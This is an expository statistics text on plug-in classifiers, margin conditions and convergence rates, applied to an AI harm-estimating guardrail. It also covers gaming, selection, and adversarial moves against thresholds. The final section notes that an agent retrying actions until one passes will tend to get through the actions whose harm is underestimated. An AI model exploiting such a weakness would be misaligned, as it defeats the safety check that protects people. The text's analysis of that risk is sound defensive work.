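| up to 0.01 | 20% | 1 | 0.0020 |
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 40% | 0.27 | 0.0022 |
| 0.02 to 0.04 | 80% | 0.0007 | 0.00002 |
| beyond 0.04 | 100% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | practically zero |

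The bound totals 0.0042. The actual excess risk of such an estimator is about 0.000024, because its errors are unrelated to η and have variance 0.0475/10,000 near the cutoff. Part of the gap comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for outcomes as variable as fair coin flips. With the true variance near η = 0.05 and a slightly wider core, the same argument gives about 0.0008.

The sharpened L₂ bound gives 0.0010 for the same estimator, about the same as the shell bound at this sample size. The shell bound falls faster as the data grows. With a million outcomes per estimate, it is about 0.000008, while the L₂ bound is about 0.000045.

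### Smoothness, dimension and the rate

To relate a_n to the number of examples, we need to know how many past cases can inform an estimate at x. Each case has d numerical features. Past cases rarely match x exactly, so the estimator has to use nearby ones, and how far away they can be depends on how smoothly η varies.

The smoothness β measures how smoothly η varies with x. For β ≤ 1, η(x) and η(x′) differ by at most L‖x − x′‖^β for some constant L. For larger β, a polynomial of degree below β that matches η and its derivatives at x must approximate η(x′) to within L‖x − x′‖^β. With β = 2, for example, the slope of η changes only gradually.

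Audibert and Tsybakov use a local polynomial estimator, which fits a polynomial to the outcomes of past cases within about a distance h of x and uses the polynomial's value at x as the estimate. This estimate has two kinds of error.

- The polynomial doesn't match η exactly inside the window. This error is of order h^β and shrinks with the window.
- The outcomes in the window are random. If the population is spread evenly, the window holds about nh^d examples, so this error is of order 1/√(nh^d) and grows as the window shrinks.

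The two are equal at h = n^(−1/(2β+d)), where both are of order n^(−β/(2β+d)). Audibert and Tsybakov prove that the estimator then satisfies the exponential inequality with a_n = n^(2β/(2β+d)). The shell argument turns this into

excess risk ≤ constant · n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)).

The theorem requires the density of cases to lie between two positive constants wherever cases occur, and the region where they occur to have no very thin spikes. Kohler and Krzyżak give simpler proofs of the same rate for β ≤ 1, for estimators that take the share of harmful outcomes among past cases in a ball around x or in the same grid cell as x. They drop the upper limit on the density. For the nearest-neighbour method, which averages a fixed number of the most similar past cases, their bound has an extra logarithmic factor. With β = 1, d = 2 and α = 1, the rate without this factor is n^(−1/2), or 0.001 at a million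 examples. The factor is (ln n)², which multiplies that rate by about 191.

The values d = 2, β = 2 and α = 1 cover the running example if cases are points (x₁, x₂) spread uniformly over the square [−1, 1]² and η(x) = 0.05 + 0.05x₁. With a million examples, the window is about 0.1 wide and holds about 10,000 of them, and the error is about 0.01.

| Assumption | Rate | n = 10,000 | n = 1 million | n = 100 million |
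|---|---|---|---|---|
| no margin condition | n^(−1/3) | 0.046 | 0.01 | 0.0022 |
| α = 1, evenly spread population | n^(−2/3) | 0.0022 | 0.0001 | 0.000005 |
| same, but through the L₂ lemma | n^(−4/9) | 0.017 | 0.0022 | 0.0003 |
| α = 1, poorly spread population | n^(−1/2) | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

These values leave out constants that are not small. In the running example, C₀ alone multiplies the second row by 20. The rates are a more reliable guide to how much extra data lowers the bound. Cutting the bound tenfold takes 1,000 times as much data without a margin condition. With α = 1, it takes 32 times as much if the population is evenly spread and 100 times as much if it is poorly spread.

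The rate is much slower in high dimensions. With d = 20 instead of 2, the rate at β = 2 and α = 1 is n^(−1/6), which is 0.1 for a million examples. That is larger than the excess risk of any rule in the running example. In high dimensions, the theorem therefore gives a useful bound only if η is extremely smooth or depends on only a few of the features.

### Why no method can do better

Audibert and Tsybakov also prove that when αβ ≤ d, no classifier, plug-in or not, has a faster worst-case rate over this class of populations. Their proof constructs a population whose best decisions can't be reliably determined from a sample of size n.

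Suppose we divide the space of cases into q^d equal cells and, in some of them, give η a small bump above or below the cutoff, chosen by coin flip. Smoothness limits the height of a bump in a cell of width 1/q to about q^(−β). Everywhere else η equals the cutoff, so errors there add no excess risk. Each cell receives about n/q^d examples, and it takes about q^(2β) examples to tell whether a bump goes up or down. When q is of order n^(1/(2β+d)), the sample is just too small for this, and any classifier gets a fixed fraction of the bumps wrong.

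The margin condition limits the share of cases under bumps to about q^(−αβ), and guessing a bump's direction wrongly adds about q^(−β) of excess risk for each case under it. Multiplying the two gives q^(−β(1+α)), the rate in the theorem. The example with a million examples has 100 cells of 10,000 examples each, and the margin condition allows only one bump, about 0.01 high. Guessing its direction wrongly adds 0.01 of excess risk on 1% of the cases, or 0.0001 overall.

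If αβ > d, the margin condition allows less than one cell, and the lower-bound argument fails. This happens for the running example with a single feature and β = 2. The lower bound also concerns the worst population in a class, and the one in the proof, with 99% of its cases exactly at the cutoff, is very different from the running example. In the running example η is a plane, so a learner who knew this could fit one plane to all million examples and have an excess risk of about 0.0000005.

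### Populations with thin regions

Some kinds of action are much rarer than others, so the density of cases may come arbitrarily close to zero. Without a lower limit on the density, the best possible rate is

n^(−(1+α)β/((2+α)β+d)),

which Audibert and Tsybakov again prove in both directions. For α = d/β, as in the example, this is always n^(−1/2).

The worst population now puts its borderline cases where examples are scarce. With a million examples, it has about 32 cells that together hold only 3% of the population, so each receives about 1,000 examples. With so few examples, bumps of about 0.03 can go undetected, and the loss is 3% of 0.03, or about 0.001. In the evenly spread population, each cell had 10,000 examples and the undetected bump was 0.01 high.

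The hybrid method that attains this rate lists candidate functions for η, spaced so that every smooth function lies within ε of one of them. It then turns each candidate into a plug-in rule and keeps the rule with the fewest errors on the training sample. In the example, the right spacing is about 0.03, which requires on the order of e³² candidates, or tens of trillions, even with favourable constants. The rate is therefore statistically achievable, but the method requires too much computation to run.

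Kohler and Krzyżak analyse window and grid estimators, which people can run in practice. Without any assumption on the density, and for β ≤ 1, these estimators have the rate n^(−β(1+α)/((3+α)β+d)). With β = 1, d = 2 and α = 1, this is n^(−1/3), compared with n^(−2/5) for the hybrid and n^(−1/2) for an evenly spread population. At a million examples, the three values are 0.01, 0.004 and 0.001. When β = 1, their rate improves on the L₂ route only if dα > 2, and in this example the two are equal.

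These rates describe an average over training samples, but an operator usually trains a guardrail once and has to live with the result. Pentacaput (2011), in *Optimal exponential bounds on the accuracy of classification*, studies the probability that the excess risk exceeds a level λ, with no assumption on the density. The answer changes at a critical level of the same order as the average rate, which is 0.001 in the example. Below that level, every classifier faces some population on which it exceeds λ with at least a fixed probability. Above it, the best achievable probability falls like

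exp(−K n λ^((2+α)/(1+α))),

where K is a constant. The power of λ is 2 without a margin condition, 3/2 at α = 1 and 1 with a hard margin. For λ = 0.01 and a million examples, nλ^((2+α)/(1+α)) is 100, 1,000 and 10,000 in the three cases. The complexity of η affects the critical level but not this power. The matching lower bound holds for one specially chosen spread of cases, so other populations may do better.

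### Plug-in rules against minimising training errors

When Audibert and Tsybakov wrote, many theorists thought plug-in rules were inferior to empirical risk minimisation. Empirical risk minimisation picks the decision rule in a class that makes the fewest errors on the training sample, without estimating η.

The argument rested on proven rates. With nothing but smoothness, plug-in rules have the rate n^(−β/(2β+d)), which is always slower than n^(−1/2) and gets much worse as d grows, and by Yang's theorem no classifier can improve on it. Empirical risk minimisation has the rate n^(−1/2) in any dimension, provided the set of cases to be blocked comes from a class that is not too complex. The complexity is a number ρ between 0 and 1. Approximating every set in the class to within a probability ε takes about exp(ε^(−ρ)) sets, and smoother boundaries have a smaller ρ. With a margin condition,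 risk minimisation improves to

n^(−(1+α)/(2+α+αρ)),

which approaches 1/n when α is large and ρ is small. Two conjectures grew out of this work: that 1/n is the best possible fast rate, and that plug-in rules generally converge more slowly than risk minimisers.

Audibert and Tsybakov disproved the conjectures that excess risk can fall no faster than n^(−1) and that plug-in rules generally converge more slowly than empirical risk minimisation. Plug-in rules had looked slow because earlier proofs bounded their excess risk through the mean absolute or mean squared error, where the margin condition helps little or not at all. In two dimensions, for example, sets with twice-smooth boundaries have ρ = 1/2. With a million examples and no margin condition, the plug-in rate gives 0.01 and the risk-minimisation rate gives 0.001. With α = 1, the order reverses, and the plug-in rate gives 0.0001 while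 the risk-minimisation rate, n^(−4/7), gives 0.0004.

Neither comparison is quite fair, because results for plug-in rules assume that η is smooth, while those for risk minimisers assume that the boundary between blocked and allowed cases is simple. Neither property implies the other. If η is 0 on one side of a straight line and 0.1 on the other, the boundary is simple, but η jumps there, so it is not smooth. Conversely, η(x) = 0.05 + 0.02(x₁³ − x₂²) is a polynomial and therefore smooth, but its boundary at a cutoff of 0.05 comes to a sharp point at the origin.

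The dispute was mainly about which assumption is natural, and less about procedures, because the hybrid method minimises training errors over a list of plug-in rules and still reaches the best rate for a smooth η. Audibert and Tsybakov argue that smoothness of η is the natural assumption for boosting and support vector machines, two popular methods that fit a function and then threshold it. For boosting with a single feature and an η that may jump but has bounded total variation, earlier work had proved a rate of n^(−4/9) at α = 1. The hybrid method gets arbitrarily close to n^(−1/2), so the earlier rate was not the best possible.

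The two assumptions do differ in kind on one point. Massart and Nédélec proved that even with a hard margin and a very simple class of decision rules, the best worst-case rate is (ln n)/n. Restricting the class of rules does not constrain how similar cases relate to each other, so the worst population can contain types of action so rare that the sample misses them. An action type with probability 1/n is absent from a sample of size n about 37% of the time, and a wrong guess about it adds excess risk of order 1/n. With a smooth η and an evenly spread population, every case has neighbours in a large sample, and their outcomes determine the decision.

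The logarithmic gap that Hanneke and colleagues closed in 2026 concerns risk minimisation. With a million examples, ln n is about 14, so a logarithmic factor can matter as much in practice as a modest change in the exponent of n.

### Rates faster than 1/n

The plug-in rate beats 1/n when β(1 + α) > 2β + d, which is the same as (α − 1)β > d. (The published paper prints this condition as αβ > d, which doesn't follow from its own exponent. The preprint by Audibert and Tsybakov has it right.)

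No population meets the condition if its density is bounded away from zero and η crosses the cutoff in the interior of its support. By the proposition on smooth crossings, α · min(1, β) is then at most 1. If β ≥ 1, α is at most 1, so (α − 1)β is at most 0. If β < 1, α is at most 1/β, so (α − 1)β is at most 1 − β, which is less than 1 and therefore less than d. The cases near the crossing keep the rate slower than 1/n.

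Super-fast rates therefore need an unusual population. For the quadratic touch, where α = d/2, the rate with d = 10 and β = 5 is n^(−1.5). But the best rule for this population allows every action, so a guardrail that allowed everything without looking at any data would have no excess risk. The rate only measures how quickly the learner stops making mistakes that this guardrail never makes.

Audibert and Tsybakov remark that a super-fast rate requires one of the two decisions to apply to a set of zero volume, which is too strong. A counterexample is a population that fills two solid cones touching only at their tips, with η above the cutoff in one, below it in the other, and changing linearly along their common axis. The share of cases with η within t of the cutoff is then of order t^d, so α = d. With d = 3 and β = 4, the rate is about n^(−1.45), though both decisions are common. The argument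 requires only that the crossing point be on the edge of the population, not inside it. Audibert and Tsybakov's lower bound doesn't cover this case, so it doesn't rule out even faster rates.

In the thin-region result, where the density may fall to zero, the exponent (1 + α)β/((2 + α)β + d) is below 1 for every α, so neither the 1/n rate nor super-fast rates are attainable.

### Hard margins

With a hard margin t₀, the excess risk can fall exponentially in n. A decision can be wrong only if the estimation error is at least t₀, so the estimate doesn't have to converge to η. A window of fixed size is enough if η varies by less than t₀ inside it, because the number of examples in the window grows with n. The chance of an error larger than t₀ then falls like exp(−Kn) for some constant K > 0. Audibert and Tsybakov prove this for any smoothness β > 0. Koltchinskii and Beznosova had a similar result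 for a different estimator with β = 1.

However, the constant K may be tiny. Suppose the margin is 0.01 on either side of a cutoff of 0.05, each window holds 1% of the examples, and smoothing shifts the estimate by up to 0.005 towards the cutoff. For a case at the edge of the margin, a wrong decision then requires a random error of about 0.005 in the same direction. The chance of this is about 23% with 100,000 examples, 1% with a million, and one in five trillion with ten million. In this example, the exponential rate isn't useful until the sample approaches a million.

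The same population also satisfies the ordinary margin condition, so a bound with a modest α is more useful than the exponential one to an operator with 100,000 examples.

### When α and β are unknown

Setting the plug-in rule's window width requires β but not α when the population is evenly spread. The methods above for populations with thin regions require both. Kohler and Krzyżak use a window of width n^(−1/(d+(3+α)β)), and the hybrid's spacing also depends on α.

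An operator who doesn't know β can train several versions with different window widths and choose among them by their decision cost on fresh labelled examples. The counting argument in the proof for the hybrid applies to any finite list of rules. It implies that choosing among M candidates on n fresh examples gives an excess risk of at most a constant times the best candidate's, plus a term of order

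(ln M / n)^((1+α)/(2+α)).

Comparing exponents shows that, apart from the factor ln M, this extra term shrinks at least as fast as the plug-in rate whenever αβ ≤ d, which is also the range in which the lower bound holds. With 20 window widths, a million fresh examples and α = 1, the term is about 0.0002, against 0.0001 for the plug-in rate, ignoring constants. So not knowing α or β slows the rate only slightly, at least in this range.

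The operator can't get a trustworthy statement of how accurate the estimates are in this way. A confidence band is a pair of curves that enclose η with high probability. Minsker (2011), in *Plug-in Approach to Active Learning*, points out that no method can build confidence bands for η that are as narrow as possible for every smoothness β up to 1 without knowing β. A function may look smooth in the sample but have sharp bumps too small for the sample to reveal. Minsker therefore adds a condition that rules out such functions. It holds, for example, when the slope of η stays away from zero near the decision boundary.

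Minsker uses confidence bands to reduce the number of labels needed. In many applications cases are plentiful but labels take a lot of work, because a person has to work out what each action did or would have done. Active learning lets the learner choose which cases to label. His method estimates η from a first batch of labels, draws a confidence band, and finds the cases where the band contains the cutoff. The next batch of labels comes only from those cases, which narrows the band there, and the process repeats.

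A rough calculation gives the gain. If the current error near the cutoff is t, the cases still in doubt make up a share of about t^α of the population. Concentrating N labels on them is like having N/t^α labels spread over everything. Replacing n by N/t^α in the usual balance and solving for t gives an error of N^(−β/(2β+d−αβ)), and hence an excess risk of order

N^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d−αβ)).

Minsker proves that no active learner has a faster worst-case rate when αβ ≤ d, and that his method nearly attains this rate for β ≤ 1 without needing α or β as inputs. With β = 1, d = 2 and α = 1, the exponent rises from 1/2 to 2/3. At a million labels, the rate is then 0.0001, compared with 0.001 for random labelling, and about 32,000 well-chosen labels match a million random ones. Without a margin condition, α is 0 and the formula reduces to the rate for random labelling, because the uncertain cases are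 not confined to a small part of the population where labels could be concentrated.

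## When cases gather near the cutoff

The margin condition describes a population, so it can fail when the population changes. In the running example, α = 1 and C₀ = 20 because the true harm probabilities are spread evenly around the cutoff. That spread may change once the guardrail is in use. Users may propose other kinds of action, someone may select actions that only just pass, and people may alter their actions in response to the cutoff.

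### A different mix of cases

Suppose that the true probability η(x) of each case stays the same and only the mix of cases changes. Let P be the old population and P′ the new one, and let Δ again stand for |η(X) − c|. If cases near the cutoff become at most w times as common, then

P′(0 < Δ ≤ t) ≤ w · P(0 < Δ ≤ t) ≤ wC₀t^α.

The new population satisfies the margin condition with the same α and with wC₀ in place of C₀. The uniform-error bound becomes wC₀ε^(1+α). For this bound, "near the cutoff" only needs to mean within ε of it. With w = 3 and ε = 0.005, the bound in the running example rises from 0.0005 to 0.0015. Reducing it to 0.0005 again requires an estimator with ε = 0.0029.

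If we know only the average error of the estimates, we need a stronger assumption, because the cases that become more common may be the ones with the worst estimates. Suppose that no kind of case, near the cutoff or far from it, becomes more than w times as common. Wrongly decided cases add to excess risk in proportion to how common they are, so the excess risk of a fixed rule then grows by a factor of at most w.

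No finite w exists if the new population contains kinds of case that the old one lacked. *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (2018) handles this with a "transfer exponent", which measures how thinly the old population covers the regions where new cases are common. Depending on the exponent, labelled examples from the new population may improve the classifier a little or a lot. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) takes a similar approach to estimating a regression function. If η itself differs between the two populations, the old α and C₀ give no information about the new ones. *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification* (2019) therefore places the margin assumption on the new population.

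The exponent itself fails if a fixed share m of cases moves to within ε of the cutoff, however small ε is. A wrong decision on one of these cases costs up to ε, so the bound becomes

excess risk ≤ (1 − m) · C₀ε^(1+α) + mε.

With m = 10% and ε = 0.005, the two terms are 0.00045 and 0.0005. If a better estimator reduces ε tenfold and the lump of cases moves proportionally closer to the cutoff, the first term falls by a factor of 100 and the second by only 10. For small ε, the second term dominates and the excess risk is again of order ε, as it was with no margin condition. If the lump instead stays at a fixed distance s from the cutoff, it causes no wrong decisions once ε is below s.

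### Choosing the highest estimate that passes

Cases can gather at the cutoff even if nobody changes any of them. Suppose the guardrail's errors in the running example are uniform between −0.005 and 0.005 and unrelated to η. Someone draws 100 candidate actions at random and, from those that pass, takes the one with the highest estimate, perhaps because riskier actions tend to be more useful.

The guardrail wrongly allows a randomly drawn action about 1.25% of the time. This happens only when the true probability is between 0.05 and 0.055 and the estimate is far enough below it. The guardrail wrongly allows the chosen action about 40% of the time.

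1. Estimates near the cutoff have density 10, so among 100 candidates the highest one that passes is on average about 0.001 below the cutoff, or 0.049.
2. An action with an estimate of 0.049 is equally likely to have any true probability from 0.044 to 0.054, and 40% of that range lies above 0.05.

No chosen action has a true probability above 0.055, so the guarantee on each single estimate still holds.

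| Number of candidates | Wrongly allowed, errors up to 0.005 | Excess risk per chosen action | Wrongly allowed, errors up to 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25% | 0.00002 | 0.125% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.00019 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 40% | 0.00085 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 49% | 0.0012 | 40% |

If the number of candidates grows tenfold and the estimator becomes ten times more accurate, the share of wrong decisions stays the same. If only the number of candidates grows, this share approaches one half and the excess risk approaches ε/4, which is linear in ε.

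Choosing one case out of N also changes the mix of cases, with w at most N, because the chosen case can be of a given kind only if at least one of the N candidates is. With 100 candidates, the margin condition still holds with α = 1, but the constant may be as high as 2,000. The resulting bound, 2,000ε², is smaller than the margin-free bound ε only if ε is below 0.0005.

An action that the Bayes rule would block can be chosen only if its estimate is too low. An action with η = 0.053 needs an estimate at least 0.003 too low. Among actions with η below 0.05, those with upward errors are more likely to be chosen, because these errors bring their estimates closer to the cutoff. In this example the two effects cancel, so the errors of the chosen actions average zero.

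Harm follows 4.9% of the chosen actions, compared with 2.5% of randomly drawn actions that pass. A perfect estimator would not reduce the 4.9%, because the same person would choose actions whose true probability of harm is just below 0.05. Excess risk does not measure this effect, because it compares two rules on the same set of actions.

Errors add harm if the choice depends on the true probability as well as the estimate. This can happen unintentionally, when whatever makes an action attractive also makes it risky in a way the estimator misses. Suppose someone takes the passing action with the highest η out of 100 candidates. About 72% of the actions chosen have η above the cutoff, their estimates are too low by 0.003 on average, and harm follows 5.1% of them.

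### Responses to a published cutoff

People may also change their cases once they know the rule. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model this as a game. The Jury publishes a classifier, and the Contestant may then alter each case before it is classified, at a cost known to both. Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so the Contestant gains from altering a case only if this turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2. The Contestant then picks the accepted version with the lowest cost. The Jury's score is the share of cases it classifies correctly according to their original features. The paper's introductory example is a school that selects students by the number of books at home, which predicts success until parents start buying books to get their children in.

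If larger changes cost more, the least costly change that gets an action accepted moves its estimate exactly to the cutoff. Suppose that in the running example the estimates are exact before anyone responds, lowering an estimate by 0.01 costs 2, and changing an estimate does not change the true probability. Then actions with η between 0.05 and 0.06 all end up with an estimate of 0.05, and the guardrail allows them. These actions make up 10% of the population, and the excess risk is 0.0005, the same as with a cutoff of 0.06 and no response.

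The Jury can anticipate the response by publishing a cutoff of 0.04. Actions with η between 0.04 and 0.05 then move and pass, those above 0.05 would have to move too far, and the decisions match the Bayes rule. Costs like these, which depend only on the difference between a value of the new version and a value of the old one, are called separable. For separable costs, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient learning algorithm whose accuracy comes arbitrarily close to the best that any published rule can achieve. For general costs, they prove that even approximating the best accuracy is NP-hard, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist. They also tested the approach on review spam from a Brazilian social network, where it was more accurate than a standard classifier even when there was little gaming.

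The lower cutoff is right only if people respond as predicted. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) considers people whose loss aversion keeps them from changing their cases even when they would benefit. A rule built for rational responses is then too strict. In the example, if nobody responds to the cutoff of 0.04, the guardrail needlessly blocks every action between 0.04 and 0.05, and the excess risk is again 0.0005. *Beyond Rational Illusion* also argues that a wrong prediction of the population matters only where it changes the number of cases near the decision boundary. This is true when the estimates far from the cutoff put each case on the correct side.

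People might instead respond by making their actions safer, which lowers the true probability along with the estimate. This is better than gaming, but it still puts many cases at the cutoff. Suppose the same 10% of actions move to an estimate of 0.05, with errors uniform within ±0.005 as before. Their true probabilities are spread between 0.045 and 0.055, so half of the actions are wrongly allowed. This adds 0.000125 to the excess risk, which is three times the excess risk of the whole original population under the same errors.

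*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models how people choose between manipulation and improvement. In every type of equilibrium it finds, people close to the threshold prefer manipulation, which takes less effort but may fail, to improvement, which is certain to work. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) lets the decision maker abstain below a threshold. In simulations with 100,000 cases per threshold, the best threshold is consistently higher when people respond strategically than when they report truthfully. The gap closes as manipulation becomes prohibitively difficult.

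Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction, where deploying a predictor changes the population it predicts. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) studies how hard it is to compute a good rule in this setting. Both theories assume that the population responds to the rule, so whether real thresholds attract cases is an empirical question.

### Evidence from real thresholds

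Economists look for such responses in the distribution of scores. If nobody can control their score precisely, the density of scores should be continuous at the cutoff. An excess of cases on the favourable side, called bunching, suggests that someone has moved or chosen them. Emmanuel Saez, for example, used a jump in the density of incomes reported to the US tax authority to measure tax avoidance.

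Regression discontinuity studies estimate the effect of a programme by comparing people just above a cutoff with people just below it, which fails if people choose their side. *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (McCrary, 2007) gives a formal two-step test for whether they do.

1. Make a fine histogram of the scores in which no bin straddles the cutoff.
2. Smooth the histogram separately on each side with weighted straight-line fits, and take the difference θ̂ between the logarithms of the two estimated densities at the cutoff.

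With n scores, a smoothing window of width h on each side and estimated densities f₊ and f₋, the standard error of θ̂ is about

√( (24/5) · (1/f₊ + 1/f₋) / (nh) ).

In the running example, the densities just above and below the cutoff are both 10. With h = 0.01 and 10,000 logged estimates, the standard error of the difference in their logarithms is 0.098. If 1% of all actions moved from within 0.01 above the cutoff to within 0.01 below it, the densities would become about 9 above and 11 below, and their logarithms would differ by 0.20, or two standard errors. The test needs no outcomes, so an operator could run it long before enough labels exist to measure η near the cutoff. But it needs the estimates for all proposed actions, including the blocked ones.

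McCrary applied the test to popular elections to the US House of Representatives from 1900 to 1990 and found no significant jump at the point where the Democratic candidate wins. Voters can hardly coordinate to produce a narrow win. In the House's roll-call votes from 1857 to 2004, he found strong evidence of manipulation at the passing threshold. Representatives can trade votes, and the bills most likely to reach the floor are those expected to pass narrowly. Choosing bills this way is the same kind of selection as picking the highest estimate that still passes.

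A Colombian poverty score, which runs from 0 for the poorest to 100, is a more direct case. Urban families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, analysed about 18 million individual records collected between 1994 and 2003. Some time after July 1997, the central government gave municipal officials the formula for the score. The estimated jump in the density at 47 was 0.024 in 1997, statistically indistinguishable from zero, then 0.868 in 1998 and 1.683 in 2001, both significant at the 1% level.

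Separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to alter a score, show a smooth distribution around 47. Camacho and Conover also checked whether local officials had become better at finding poor families. The number of interviews in poorer and richer neighbourhoods stayed roughly constant. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, so the political gain from an extra recipient seems to have mattered.

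The Colombian records also include about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% had scores below the cutoff, compared with about half of the respondents in the 1993 survey. Many scored well below it, and in one municipality about 45,000 people interviewed on a single day all had a score of 31. So manipulated scores need not be close to the cutoff, and a density test there can miss some of them. The test also misses manipulation that runs in both directions, as in McCrary's example of teachers who fail some students who had just passed and pass an equal number who had just failed.

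A jump in the scores shows that cases have gathered at the cutoff, but not where their true values lie. In Colombia, true living conditions presumably didn't change when officials got the formula, so many of the scores were wrong, some by a large amount. A plug-in rule then has larger errors in η̂ as well as more cases near the cutoff, and the uniform error bound may fail.

### Inputs moved by an adversary

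A theory of the worst case has to allow every case to move in the most damaging way. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, let an adversary move each input by a distance of up to r before the classifier sees it, with a cutoff of 1/2 and features between 0 and 1. They compare the resulting error rate with that of the Bayes rule on unmoved inputs, and call the difference adversarial excess risk. They prove that it lies between one half and one times the sum of two quantities:

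- the ordinary excess risk;
- the probability that a case lies within r of a point that the classifier labels differently.

The second quantity depends on the shape of the classifier's decision boundary, and it can be large even if the classifier gets every unaltered case right.

The best worst-case rate is also a sum of two parts. The first is the plug-in rate from before, n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)), for an evenly spread population. The second depends on r but not on n. These formulas assume that η is equally smooth in every direction. If it isn't, the roughest direction determines the second part. For β up to 1, Xing and colleagues proved in 2021 that the second part is r^(β(1+α)) when the moves are random or follow a fixed plan based on the true η. Zhang and colleagues allow moves that exploit the fitted classifier, and the excess risk from these moves is much higher.

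| α | β | Moves that ignore the fitted classifier | At r = 0.01 | Worst-case moves | At r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | r² | 0.0001 | r | 0.01 |
| 1/2 | 1 | r^(3/2) | 0.001 | r^(3/4) | 0.032 |
| 1 | 1/2 | r | 0.01 | r^(2/3) | 0.046 |
| 1/2 | 2 | not covered | – | r · ln(e/r) | 0.056 |

The values omit constants. At α = β = 1, the excess risk is quadratic in r for the first kind of move and linear in r for the second. Selection similarly changed the excess risk from quadratic to linear.

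Part of the difference comes from what the adversary knows. A worst-case adversary sees the outcome Y before moving the case, so it can move a harmful action to the allowed side and a harmless one to the blocked side. In the running example with x uniform on [−1, 1], η(x) = 0.05 + 0.05x, and a guardrail that uses the true η of the input it sees, a move of up to r = 0.1 can change the estimate by up to 0.005.

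- If every blocked action within reach of the cutoff moves to the allowed side, whatever its outcome, the excess risk is 0.000125.
- If only the actions that will in fact do harm move there, it is about 0.0025.
- If harmless actions also move to the blocked side, it is about 0.0049.

The last two figures are pessimistic because people rarely know for certain whether an action will do harm. But the first figure can understate the damage done by someone who knows more about an action than the estimator does.

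The second part of the rate remains even when the classifier's designer knows the population exactly, so more data can't remove it. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a narrow region where η crosses 1/2. The classifier can ignore the region and misclassify some cases there, or it can draw a boundary through it and expose the cases on both sides to moves. Ignoring a region of width h adds about h^(β+1) to the risk, and keeping it adds about r, so it is better to ignore regions narrower than about r^(1/(β+1)). A classifier designed for moves should therefore average over wider windows than one that isn't.

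This smoothing can reduce accuracy on unmoved inputs. For d = 1, β = 1, α = 1/2 and r = n^(−1/2), the best adversarial excess risk is of order n^(−3/8), but it rises to order n^(−1/3) among classifiers that keep the best rate on unmoved inputs. At a million examples, these rates are 0.0056 and 0.01, which differ by less than a factor of two.

Zhang and colleagues also built a classifier that chooses its window by its error on moved validation inputs. On 569 breast-cancer cases with three features, its average test error over 17 values of r from 0 to 0.08 was 6.4%. Two neural networks trained to resist moved inputs averaged 6.8% and 7.0%, and two nearest-neighbour methods averaged 8.9% and 9.6%.

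## What the bounds imply when an AI harm estimate is slightly wrong

Suppose a guardrail underestimates every probability of harm by 0.005. In the running example, it then allows the actions with η between 0.05 and 0.055, which the Bayes rule blocks. The excess risk is 0.000125, or 125 cost units per million proposed actions. But the expected number of harms over the same million actions rises 21%, from 12,500 to 15,125.

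### Harms and excess risk

The two figures are consistent. The guardrail allows 50,000 more actions than the Bayes rule does. About 2,625 of them do harm, which adds 2,494 units of loss. The other 47,375 are harmless, and allowing them removes 2,369 units of loss from needless refusals. The excess risk is only the difference, 125 units, because the avoided refusals offset most of the added harm.

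The same accounting works for any rule. An action that the guardrail wrongly allows does harm with probability η = c + (η − c). An action that it wrongly blocks would have done harm with probability η = c − (c − η). Adding the first kind and subtracting the second gives

change in expected harms = c × (change in the share of actions allowed) + excess risk.

In the example, this is 0.05 × 50,000 + 125 = 2,625. The first term depends on how many decisions change and in which direction, and is usually much larger than the second.

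| Error in every estimate | Actions allowed per million | Expected harms | Excess risk in cost units |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 500,000 | 12,500 | 0 |
| too low by 0.001 | 510,000 | 13,005 | 5 |
| too low by 0.005 | 550,000 | 15,125 | 125 |
| too low by 0.01 | 600,000 | 18,000 | 500 |
| too high by 0.005 | 450,000 | 10,125 | 125 |
| no guardrail | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 12,500 |

Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.001 divides the excess risk by 100 but the number of extra harms by only 11. In general, under the margin condition, if no estimate is off by more than ε, the extra harms per action are at most cC₀ε^α + C₀ε^(1+α). The leading term of this bound has one fewer power of ε than the bound on excess risk, so at α = 1 extra harms shrink only in proportion to the error.

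Whether to use the 125-unit loss or the 2,625 extra harms depends on where the cutoff came from. If the operator thinks a harm is 19 times as bad as a needless refusal, 125 units is the whole loss, because the benefit of allowing more harmless actions nearly offsets the extra harms. If a regulator or a company policy set the cutoff as a limit on tolerable risk, without any cost ratio in mind, nothing justifies offsetting the harms this way. The loss also depends heavily on the ratio. If a harm is 100 times as bad as a refusal, the loss from allowing the same 50,000 actions is about 2,130 units instead of 125, with the two costs again scaled to sum to one.

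### Slightly wrong everywhere or slightly wrong on average

The figure of 15,125 harms assumes that no estimate is off by more than 0.005. If 0.005 is only an average, some estimates can be off by much more, and harms are highest when the guardrail underestimates the risk of actions just above the cutoff and estimates all the others correctly.

| The 0.005 is a limit on | Actions allowed in the worst case | Expected harms per million | Excess risk in cost units |
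|---|---|---|---|
| uniform error | η up to 0.055 | 15,125 | 125 |
| root mean squared error | η up to 0.070 | 24,200 | 1,900 |
| mean absolute error | η up to 0.082 | 33,300 | 5,000 |

About 12,500 harms occur under the Bayes rule, and removing the guardrail would add 37,500. A guardrail with a mean absolute error of 0.005 can let through 55% of the added harms, compared with 7% if no estimate is off by more than 0.005.

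A uniform limit on the error also holds for any action an agent proposes, while an average error holds only for the mix of actions it was computed over. Suppose the estimates are badly wrong for 1% of actions. An agent that tries 100 different actions has a 63% chance of trying at least one of these, and if it keeps trying until something passes, the actions that pass will be those whose harm is badly underestimated.

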